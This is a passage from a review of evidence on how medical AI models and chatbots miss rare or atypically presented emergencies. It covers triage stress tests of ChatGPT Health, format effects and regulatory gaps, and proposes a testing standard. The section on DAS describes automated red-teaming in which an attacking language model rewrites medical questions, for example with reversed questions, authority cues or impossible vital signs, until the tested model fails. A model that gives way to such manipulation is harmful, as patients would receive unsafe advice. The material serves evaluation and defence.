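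Making the models larger barely helped on atypical images. Between the smallest and largest models in one family, which differ more than 100-fold in number of parameters, accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones. Telling the models that the image might show a rare variant raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points in seven of eight models and lowered it by six in the other. Giving three leading models more or less time to reason changed their accuracy on atypical images by at most four points, in no consistent direction.

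A more specific hint had a much larger effect. Mayer and colleagues told GPT-5 that an image probably showed atypical anatomy and suggested a particular answer, with instructions to reject it if the image contradicted it. Accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images, where the suggestion was correct, but fell from 80% to 42% on typical images, where it was wrong. A referral note with a mistaken suspicion might similarly reduce accuracy.

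### What the anatomy results mean for emergencies

Few of these variants are emergencies, and people can live for decades with a sixth finger or a horseshoe kidney. The benchmark is relevant here because it isolates one kind of failure, in which a model gives the answer that is usually right even though the image shows something else. A model that fails this way might diagnose a heart attack in a patient with chest pain and an abnormal ECG when the scan shows a torn aorta, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

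In a small follow-up, Mayer and colleagues asked three models to choose between two clinical decisions for 70 of the images. One question was whether to refer a pregnant patient for genetic counselling or continue with routine scans. The earlier pattern reversed, with GPT-5 right for 89% of atypical images and 23% of typical ones, because it mostly chose the more cautious option whatever the image showed. In an emergency department, a model like this would miss fewer patients than its poor image reading suggests, but it would send too many others for tests.

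The scores are also out of date. The leading models in the study came out in 2025 and have since been followed by newer ones, but published results for those on this benchmark are hard to find. Newer models may do much better, partly because the images come from public websites and may have been in their training data. If a new model scores 90%, testers should check it on unpublished images before concluding that the weakness is gone.

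Researchers can apply the same idea to real emergencies if a hospital shares its archive. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) tested a new vision-language model on 1,047 chest X-rays from a hospital network in India. Radiologists labelled each image for five serious findings, including pneumothorax and free air in the abdomen. Each finding appeared in 2.6% to 5.2% of the images, or about 27 to 54 cases. Even if the model caught all 27 cases of the rarest finding, that would support only the claim that its sensitivity is above 89%. The researchers also chose the alert thresholds on the same X-rays they used to report the results, which makes the scores look better than they would on new patients. But they estimated how much better by repeatedly splitting the data.

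For a second test, Ranjit and colleagues collected 122 patients with an enlarged organ or blood vessel confirmed by CT scan. The scan is more reliable than another reading of the same X-ray, which might repeat the original mistake. An equivalent set for dissection would pair normal-looking chest X-rays with CT scans that show the tear.

### Choosing between artificial and real patients

Generating patients takes little work once the software exists. Pias and colleagues produced 177,507 of them, and two doctors reviewed only 18. Collecting real cases is slow. To assemble 200 images, Mayer and colleagues had to search several public collections, obtain permission for some images and remove markings that gave away the answer. Ranjit and colleagues needed radiologists to read more than a thousand X-rays to find a few dozen cases of each emergency.

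Real patients have the advantage that their anatomy is possible and someone can check the correct answer. Anyone can count the fingers in a photograph, but nobody can observe whether an artificial patient would have died. Generated images would have both problems, since the anatomy they show might be impossible and there would be no real patient to check the answer against. Mayer and colleagues suggest using such images to train models on rare anatomy, but warn that there may be too few real examples to make the images realistic.

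Published case collections probably favour clear examples over confusing ones. Artificial patients can cover a wider range, including combinations that no hospital has recorded and every value between a healthy reading and a fatal one, so they are good for finding the point at which a model stops reacting.

For dissection, the best option may be to combine the two. A tester could start with the record of a patient whose scan confirmed the tear, instead of a healthy survivor's, and then remove the complaint of pain, add signs of infection, or insert a relative's remark. The diagnosis stays certain because the scan is real. A clinician would still have to check that the altered record could belong to one person. Ensuring this is also the main difficulty with the written cases researchers use to test chatbots.

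## Stress tests of chatbots on medical emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers health questions and can read the medical records of users in the United States. A month later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patients needed. News stories such as Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* repeated the figure. All the under-triaged cases came from two written scenarios, an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis. The chatbot sent every patient in the study with anaphylaxis or an aortic dissection to the emergency room.

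### Thirty scenarios in 960 messages

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios as messages from a patient. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added test results, vital signs and examination findings. The researchers made 16 variants of each of these 60 versions by changing four details: whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient was Black or of unstated race, whether the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. They sent each of the 960 messages in a new conversation between January 9 and 11.

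ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. The message included instructions to use only the information given and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had independently set the correct answers from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one answer for half of the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring answers for the other half, which were edge cases.

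On the vignettes with a single correct level of urgency, the chatbot was right for 35% of patients who could stay at home, 93% of those who needed to see a doctor within weeks, 77% of those who needed to see one within two days, and 48% of emergencies. Each figure comes from only two to five scenarios.

Only two of the 30 scenarios had the emergency room as the sole correct answer. In twelve others, including appendicitis and bleeding from the upper gut, seeing a doctor within 48 hours was also a correct answer. A chatbot could therefore get full marks without sending someone with appendicitis to the emergency room.

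### Asthma, ketoacidosis and four textbook emergencies

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, blood oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which suggests the patient's breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the carbon dioxide but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

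The other patient is 23, has type 1 diabetes and is developing ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. In the answers the researchers counted as misses, ChatGPT Health recognised the condition but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

A peer reviewer objected that two scenarios were too few to support the paper's main claim. In response, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies on January 27. The table shows how many answers under-triaged the patient.

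| Scenario | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The first two rows contain 33 misses in 64 answers, which is the published rate of 52%. Asthma accounts for 28 of the misses. Including the textbook emergencies would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Both percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice.

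The number of answers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The same reviewer pointed out that 960 messages are not 960 tests if the variations barely affect the output, which is what the design effect measures. If each scenario counts once, a perfect score on four textbook emergencies is evidence only that the miss rate for emergencies of that kind is below 53%. The one dissection scenario describes "sudden severe tearing chest pain radiating to the back". Getting it right 32 times shows that ChatGPT Health recognises the textbook description, but is little evidence that it would recognise other dissections.

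Another reviewer suggested that errors occur at the extremes because extreme cases are scarce in the training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added this to their discussion as a possible explanation. Their results fit it poorly, since ChatGPT Health did worst on asthma, a common disease, and made no errors on dissection, which is far rarer. How a patient presents probably mattered more than how rare the disease is. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI may have updated the product between the two test dates.

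### What a relative's reassurance changed

Adding reassuring remarks directly tests one kind of perturbation. Among the edge cases, ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its baseline answer in 3.3% of messages without a remark and 13.3% of messages with one. The published odds ratio, which compares messages about the same vignette, is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The pooled percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

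This is good evidence that the remarks changed answers, but weaker evidence that they made the advice more dangerous. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. Only three of the 480 answers to edge cases fell below the range the physicians accepted.

The remarks had no significant effect on the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.9% of these patients without a remark and 13.4% with one. Of these 35 misses, 28 came from the asthma scenario, where the chatbot was usually wrong anyway, so a remark could hardly make its results worse. Half of the messages about textbook emergencies included a remark, and ChatGPT Health still chose the emergency room every time, including for 16 messages about the dissection.

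Adding normal laboratory results had a much clearer effect in one of the psychiatric scenarios, although they were irrelevant to the risk of suicide. The patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. A banner with a link to a crisis line appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. When Ramaswamy and colleagues extended the test to seven scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 conversations, and adding laboratory results had no consistent effect. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often with the results than without them.

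### The same cases in other answer formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of the under-triage rate came from the test's format, which required chatbots to reply with one of four letters, something most people don't ask for. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so they ran two studies on general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

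The first study used 17 new scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction. Five models received the scenarios either in the original study's format or as ordinary patient messages that they could answer freely. Average accuracy was 63.6% in the original format and 70.1% with ordinary messages.

The gap was much larger on an asthma scenario where only the answer format changed. Each model answered 25 times with a letter and 25 times in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 letter answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they answered in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

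An earlier version of the paper reported only this study and concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The current version adds a second study that found the opposite, so it no longer supports that conclusion as a general claim.

In the second study, six models answered the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variants. The researchers also had a language model rewrite each vignette in a patient's words without adding or removing any facts. A second physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. The six models answered each version both by choosing a letter and in free text. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

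| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, with letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

On the four emergency vignettes, two versions each of the asthma attack and ketoacidosis, free-text answers produced many more apparent misses than letter answers did. All of these misses were Cs, but most of the underlying advice was more urgent than a C indicates. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

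The four-letter scale has no level for "today". The scoring language models had to ignore conditional advice, so they gave these replies a C, which means waiting up to 48 hours. When the models had to choose a letter for the same message, they chose D in all 12 runs.

Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free replies made emergency care conditional on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. In a real conversation the patient could answer, and the advice might change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important experiment missing from this field, including from their own work, is one that gives the model scripted answers to its questions.

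Instructions can affect scores as much as the answer format does. When the researchers told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a problem is from how urgent it is, GPT-5.3 Instant's score on the rewritten vignettes rose from 74.2% in free text to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. Differences of this size could easily reverse a ranking of models, although each model answered only once per vignette with these instructions and the required form of the answer had also changed.

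### What survives of the 52%

In the reply, the rate for the same six models ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format, so 52% is not a stable property of chatbots in general. But the format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. On the asthma vignette with test results, in the original format, the six other models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose C for the identical message and for 12 of its 15 variants. Part of the reason may be that ChatGPT Health runs on a smaller and cheaper model, which the study log lists as a version of GPT-5 mini.

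For asthma without test results, however, the six models chose the emergency room in only 4 of 12 runs in the original format. When they replied in free text, they did so in 1 of 6 runs with the original wording and in none of 12 with the patient's words, so ChatGPT Health was not unusual in missing it. Whether it was a miss is disputed. The three physicians in the original study relied on guidelines when they classified the attack as an emergency, but the physician who checked the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed, and rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe. That is one physician's opinion on a small sample, but some of the measured error may be disagreement among doctors.

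An appendix to the reply also reports a more worrying result about reassurance. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 16 variants of each of the two emergencies without test results, once per variant. For ketoacidosis, it recommended emergency care for all 8 messages without a reassuring remark, but for only 1 of the 8 with one. For asthma, the count fell from 5 to 2. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 32 messages. The ketoacidosis result comes from only one patient's story, but the drop from 8 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. A finding that reassurance doesn't affect one chatbot's advice in clear emergencies therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

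Neither study tested the emergencies that are hardest to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues included one anaphylaxis scenario and one dissection scenario, and classed both as having unmistakable findings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues included neither condition. The results therefore don't show what a chatbot would advise someone who collapses after a meal but has no rash, or someone whose dissection causes fainting and a weak leg but no chest pain.

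A peer reviewer of the original study argued that emergencies matter less for a consumer chatbot, because people in a true emergency will call an ambulance. Someone with sudden, tearing chest pain probably will, but someone who doesn't realise their symptoms are dangerous is much less likely to, and has more reason to ask a chatbot. Consumer chatbots may therefore be asked about textbook emergencies least often. A test of less obvious emergencies would also have to let the chatbot ask questions, since a patient having an allergic reaction without a rash may not think to mention what they ate.

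### Agents that keep changing the question

In both studies, the researchers fixed the variants in advance. In red-teaming, testers instead try to make a system fail. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, automated this with a system called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic). An attacking language model repeatedly changes a medical question, basing each new change on the tested model's previous answer, until the tested model fails or the attempts run out. *Beyond Benchmarks*, the study's 2025 preprint, describes the attacks in detail.

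The main robustness test used questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The median model answered 86% of the original questions correctly. For each of 16 models, the researchers took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and gave an attacker up to five rounds to alter each one, using six kinds of change. About 94% of the correct answers became wrong. For the most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 69%.

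These figures are close to robust error, but some of the changes alter the correct answer and so are not perturbations in the usual sense. The attacker could ask which treatment is *not* best, replace the correct option with "None of the options are correct", or insert a physically impossible vital sign. Asking the reverse question was the most effective attack, with an average success rate of 60%. Misreading the question in this way is a real weakness, but few patients would phrase a question like that. Pan and colleagues rank such logical puzzles as the least plausible attacks, and data-entry errors and misinformation from patients among the most plausible.

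Other changes are closer to ordinary life. The attacker could add irrelevant sentences, or a cue that might lead the model to follow an authority or a recent case. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from a research centre that several of the authors belong to, describes a patient with a minor rash who mentions that their father recently had a heart attack. The same remark would be relevant family history if the patient had chest pain.

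The researchers repeated the test on 192 cases from HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A criterion might require the reply to refer the patient to the emergency department. The attacker used three kinds of change to try to make the model fail a criterion it had previously met. Across the six best models, the attacker succeeded 76% of the time on average. This test is more relevant to triage than the exam questions, but the permitted changes again included impossible vital signs.

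A separate bias test in DAS is the most similar to the reassuring remarks in the ChatGPT Health study. The attacker added one sentence that appealed to habit, authority, a recent case or a supposed consensus, and this changed 81% of the models' recommendations. ChatGPT Health changed its answer in 13% of edge cases after a relative's remark. The models and cases differ, but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. The DAS attacker saw the model's first answer and picked the sentence most likely to change it, whereas the remarks in the ChatGPT Health study were fixed. The bias cases also have no agreed correct answer, so a changed recommendation isn't always worse.

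Pan and colleagues break down their main results by model and type of attack, not by diagnosis, so we can't tell whether it is easier to persuade a model to abandon a diagnosis of dissection than one of heart attack. The tested models, such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones. The system is designed to generate new attacks for each model, so repeating the audit on newer models should be fairly easy. Starting the audit from a set of confirmed emergencies would show how the results differ by diagnosis.

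### High averages and single failures

In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios from nine areas, including clinical accuracy, privacy and bias. Three clinicians wrote the scenarios, and many had missing, contradictory or misleading details. GPT-5 scored each response between 0 and 1, and people reviewed 10% of the scores, including all those for high-risk scenarios.

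Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. A complete failure on one scenario out of 690 lowers the average by only 0.0014, which is too little to notice. Feier and colleagues conclude that the spread of scores and the lowest score are better guides to safety than the average.

A model's lowest score is also a flawed measure of safety, because it depends on a single answer. That answer might be a dangerous recommendation or a minor slip that lost many points under the rubric, and a hospital would have to read it to know which. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had a minimum of 0.53, the same as GPT-5. By that measure, the two would be equally safe, and both much safer than Claude Opus 4.1.

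Most of the corrections human reviewers made to GPT-5's scores concerned safety-critical cases such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions. GPT-5 had tended to overrate sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step. A chatbot that comforts a patient with chest pain but doesn't mention the emergency room could therefore get a good score from an automated judge.

GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as those of other models. All nine authors worked for the company John Snow Labs. The results are broken down by area, not by diagnosis. The 690 scenarios are spread over more than 150 subdomains, so each has fewer than five on average, too few to draw conclusions about how the models handle a particular disease.

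### Harm from what the answer leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) has the most careful design of these studies. Its benchmark is built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including allergy and cardiology. The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or sending the patient to the emergency department, rather than setting one correct answer. Three physicians rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could come from taking or omitting it. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

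The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Under-triage is an omission because the reply leaves out the instruction to seek urgent care. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it, so the rates may be somewhat too high. Doing nothing carried more potential for harm than following the advice of any language model tested.

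NOHARM also checks its perturbations better than the other studies. For each case, a language model proposed 20 changes, such as an additional past illness, and specialists chose ten that altered the story but not the right advice, producing 1,000 variants in total. NOHARM reports how each system's worst result changes as the number of variants grows. The clinical tools held up better than the general-purpose models.

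These variants also give a direct estimate of how similar a model's results are across versions of one case. The intra-class correlation was between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the design effect is between 6 and 9.5, so the benchmark's 1,100 tasks carry as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. *First, do NOHARM* accounts for this by calculating confidence intervals with the original case as the unit.

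The cases are outpatient questions, mostly puzzling but not urgent, and the results cover the whole set without a breakdown by diagnosis. One published example is fairly close to anaphylaxis. A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction (a rash, blue skin and unstable blood pressure) five days after a cancer drug infusion, and wanted to continue treatment.

The reaction was over by the time her doctor asked about the next dose. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it reasonable to try again cautiously, with preventive drugs and a slower infusion. The case tests whether a model treats a known reaction as serious, not whether it would recognise one in progress.

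## What a coverage standard would have to require

Nobody has to run most of the tests that would expose a model's failures on rare emergencies. The main American and European rules ask developers to manage risks and, in some cases, to report results for subgroups of patients. None sets a minimum number of test cases for a condition such as anaphylaxis or aortic dissection.

### What current rules ask for

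The most detailed text is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance for companies that want to sell medical devices with AI in the United States. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had not finalised it as of October 2026 and had made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months.

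In the draft, the FDA warns that acceptable results in some subgroups may hide worse results in others. It recommends a confidence interval for every performance estimate and separate results by disease characteristics, age, sex, hospital and equipment. But a company needs enough patients for a statistically reliable subgroup result only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it needs only "reasonable numbers". So a company that claims accuracy for emergency patients in general, but not for anaphylaxis specifically, can test very few patients who have it.

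The draft mentions rare presentations under labelling. If the training data included only a few patients with such a presentation, users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests it as a diagnosis. This warning can't help a patient whose diagnosis the model misses, because staff then have no reason to think of it.

The FDA recommends testing robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs, where the risk justifies it. In its section on cybersecurity, it also asks for fuzz testing, in which testers feed malformed data to the software, and for attempts to break into the system. Neither test would show whether a triage program drops an alert because a relative mentions anxiety. The FDA suggests adversarial training to protect models against inputs designed to deceive them, and asks companies to explain any resulting loss of accuracy. In the two-class calculation, that loss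 fell entirely on the rare class, which an explanation based on average accuracy would not show.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on chatbots and other generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it describes benchmarks with ten elements. One is recognising dangerous situations, which includes resisting false reassurance. Others cover paraphrases, repeated runs and adversarial prompts. The FDA left open how large the samples should be in the clinical studies that follow. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

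Manufacturers also have to manage risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for this, requires them to identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and reduce risks that are too high. The manufacturer decides what counts as too high. A careful manufacturer would list a missed case of anaphylaxis as a hazard, but the standard doesn't specify how to test for it.

The EU AI Act, Europe's general law on AI, classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, to withstand input errors as far as possible, and to be suitably protected against inputs designed to cause mistakes. It sets no numerical thresholds and leaves measurement methods to later work. These duties were originally due to apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November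 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Act recognises both natural and adversarial robustness but has too little detail to guide testing in a particular field.

STARD-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2025, is a checklist for research papers on the accuracy of diagnostic AI. It extends an older checklist of what to report, including confidence intervals, the reasoning behind the sample size and the severity of disease in the patients tested. Readers of a paper that follows STARD-AI can see that a test included only seven dissections, but the checklist doesn't require researchers to test more.

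| | Results for each rare condition | Minimum number of cases | Tests with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Recommended for disease subgroups in general | None | Recommended for foreseeable changes, depending on risk |
| FDA discussion paper | Dangerous situations as a group | None; sample sizes left open | Under discussion, including false reassurance |
| ISO 14971 | No | None | No specific test |
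| EU AI Act | No | None | Robustness required, but no specific test |
| STARD-AI | Guides reporting only | None | Guides reporting only |

The American rules also cover only AI functions with a medical purpose. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain may fall outside them.

### Tests written for one product

Xian and colleagues offer a way to turn broad duties into tests. They examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks, and found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. As they point out, this proves little when nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% of the models were tested on data from outside sites, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data.

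One proposal is for developers to write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations in which the product must keep working. Each item should name a way the input can degrade and the performance measure that must hold up when it does. Developers then turn each item into a few quantitative tests.

A specification would call for realistic changes to the input, whereas attack research usually allows any change below a certain size. For a model that reads patient records, the specification would call for realistic misspellings and confusions between medical terms, while a size limit might permit any alteration of up to ten characters. For brain scans, it would call for common scanner artefacts instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The two kinds of test overlap, and size limits allow stronger mathematical guarantees. But Xian and colleagues argue that size limits include many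 inputs that would never occur, and that nothing ensures the test examples look natural.

The proposal's two worked examples show its weakness. The specification for a pharmacy chatbot has nine items, including missing patient information, dosage limits, typing errors and requests for drugs that don't exist, but none covers an emergency. A customer who asks which antihistamine to take for a swelling tongue may need epinephrine and an ambulance, and the chatbot could meet the whole specification without being tested on that question. The other example, for a program that writes reports on MRI scans, lists scanner makers, image artefacts and organs but no particular disease. Neither example sets a number of test cases or a pass mark.

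The examples are illustrations, and the format has room for more. The next table lists what a coverage standard would need to add for rare emergencies. Its middle column gives what published texts already recommend or discuss, and its last column gives inferences from the evidence on missed cases.

| Part of the standard | Published basis | Inference from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List of conditions | Hazard analysis (ISO 14971, FDA draft) | Name each rare emergency and score it separately |
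| Independent cases | Sample size justified for the main result (FDA draft) | Set a minimum for each condition |
| Presentations | Describe the range of disease in the test data (FDA draft) | Set a minimum for atypical presentations too |
| Perturbations | Realistic changes chosen for the task (Xian and colleagues) | State how hard the tester searched |
| Results | Subgroup results at each alert threshold, with intervals (FDA draft) | Count rejected cases as misses |
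| False alerts | Count excessive escalation as harm (FDA discussion paper) | Limit the total from all conditions |
| Hidden cases | Keep test data away from developers (FDA draft) | Have an independent body hold and renew them |
| Monitoring | Plan for tracking performance after release (FDA draft) | Pool rare cases across hospitals |

### Choosing the conditions

A hazard analysis has to add up the expected harm over all the visits the product will handle, because an analysis that looks at one visit at a time would rank rare emergencies near the bottom. Suppose a triage program misses a quarter of dissections, and each miss raises the patient's chance of dying by 20 percentage points. At the rate of dissections in southern Sweden, the misses would cause about 0.6 deaths per 100,000 visits, or about 64 deaths over ten million visits.

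No list could include every disease. According to Innolitics, the FDA reasons that nobody tests doctors on every situation they might meet, so testing a sample of competences should be enough for a device too. Sampling works for doctors partly because those who handle the usual cases well can usually cope with unusual ones. This inference is weaker for models, which can read typical images well and still fail on unusual anatomy, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. For conditions that can kill within hours, testing a model directly is much safer than inferring its performance from other diseases.

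A first list could cover a few dozen emergencies for which prompt treatment makes a large difference. Clinicians would then divide each emergency into presentations, starting with those that staff have missed, such as the dissection patient with signs of infection and no pain. Clinicians will overlook some presentations, so the list has to grow as hospitals report failures.

Each condition also needs its own pass mark. Fazilati and colleagues write that where failure on any class is unacceptable, a model that does badly on a rare class isn't robust, however high its average.

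### Finding and paying for the cases

Hospital archives hold enough cases of some rare emergencies to test on. Aidoc collected 205 dissections for one clearance test, and a single Thai hospital saw more than 600 episodes of anaphylaxis with skin signs in eight years. Painless dissections are too rare for this, since finding even 59 would take roughly 12 million emergency visits. A standard should set a minimum number of test cases for both kinds of emergency, and restrict how hospitals may use a product that can't meet it.

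Developers may want to fill the gap with artificial patients. In its draft, the FDA allows synthetic data if the company explains how it made the data and why they suit the purpose. It also asks companies to account for repeated observations of the same patient. A sensible rule would let testers use altered records to measure robustness but count only real, separate patients toward the minimum.

Cost is a more serious objection. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, argues that requiring evidence before release can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to the FDA's discussion paper, warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. If every company had to collect hundreds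 of rare emergency cases from a dozen hospitals, large firms would have an advantage.

A shared test set would remove most of that advantage. Finding the patients and confirming their diagnoses is expensive, but running a second company's program on the same cases costs very little. An independent body could hold the cases and charge each company a fee, or governments could pay for them. Innolitics reports that the FDA is open to shared benchmarks like this.

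The requirements should also depend on what the product does. The FDA's discussion paper ranks functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain ranks high, even though the product only provides information. The standard should require far more evidence for a program that sends patients home than for one that reminds a nurse to ask about allergies.

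### Perturbations and search effort

A coverage standard for these emergencies doesn't need to assume an attacker, since a deliberate attack on a triage program seems unlikely. Its perturbations should be ones found in real records, such as abbreviations, missing readings, facts in an unusual order and relatives' remarks. Clinicians would have to confirm that each change leaves the right answer the same.

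Testers should also search for harmful combinations of these changes. A search may find nothing because it was too weak, so the standard should require four facts about it:

- how many fixed variants the tester tried for each patient
- how many further attempts the search made after seeing the model's answers
- whether it could see the model's scores or only its final answers
- how often it found a weakness that the tester had planted in a copy of the model

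The last of these is the most informative and probably the one that testers most often leave out.

### Results, rejected cases and false alerts

Developers should report sensitivity for each condition at the threshold that hospitals will use. The FDA's draft already recommends reporting subgroup results at each available setting, and under the draft, a main result that ignores statistical uncertainty is generally unacceptable. A developer would therefore compare the lower end of the confidence interval, rather than the measured sensitivity, with the target.

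Programs that refuse some inputs need an extra rule. The FDA notes that a quality check may discard difficult cases as "low quality" and so make the remaining results look better. It suggests repeating the analysis as if the model had failed on every discarded case. Suppose a test has 181 patients with anaphylaxis, and a program rejects six records and misses two of the others. Its reported miss rate would be 1.1% (2 of 175), but its worst-case rate would be 4.4% (8 of 181). The higher figure is the right one for an emergency department, because a patient whose record is rejected gets no alert.

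Sensitivity alone is easy to achieve, because a program that raises an alert for every patient never misses anyone. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA is considering the harm from too much escalation as well as too little. Unnecessary alerts can lead to unneeded care, take staff time, worry patients and reduce trust in later alerts.

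A coverage standard can meet this objection by limiting false alerts at the same threshold used to measure sensitivity. The tester should measure false alerts in consecutive patients, not in selected controls. If no threshold meets both the sensitivity requirement and the false-alert limit, the program can't yet tell the emergency apart from other conditions well enough.

The limit on false alerts must also apply to the program as a whole. If a standard covered 25 emergencies and allowed one false alert per 100 visits for each, staff could face 25 false alerts per 100 visits from a program that had passed every test.

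### Training to the list

Once a list of emergencies exists, developers will train their models to do well on it. This helps when, for example, a company collects more cases of anaphylaxis without a rash and its model gets better at recognising them. But it does harm if the model memorises the test cases or the company neglects every emergency that isn't on the list.

Keeping the cases secret deals with the first problem. The FDA's draft recommends keeping test data away from developers and generally collecting it from different hospitals than the training data. Published benchmarks can't offer this protection. Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper lists contamination, where test cases end up in the training data, as one of their weaknesses. An independent body could publish the conditions and the kinds of perturbation but not the patients or the exact wording. It could give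 developers only a pass or fail for each condition, because detailed results would help them adjust a model to those particular patients. It would still have to replace some cases regularly.

The body could add a few unannounced emergencies to each round to discourage neglect of unlisted diseases. It shouldn't fail a model on so few cases, but it should look more closely at one that does well on every listed condition and badly on the unannounced ones.

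### Monitoring after release

No test before release can show how a model will perform after hospitals change their scanners or record systems. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports the FDA's view that tests on past data establish a baseline but aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. But when the agency clears a device because it resembles one already on the market, it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan.

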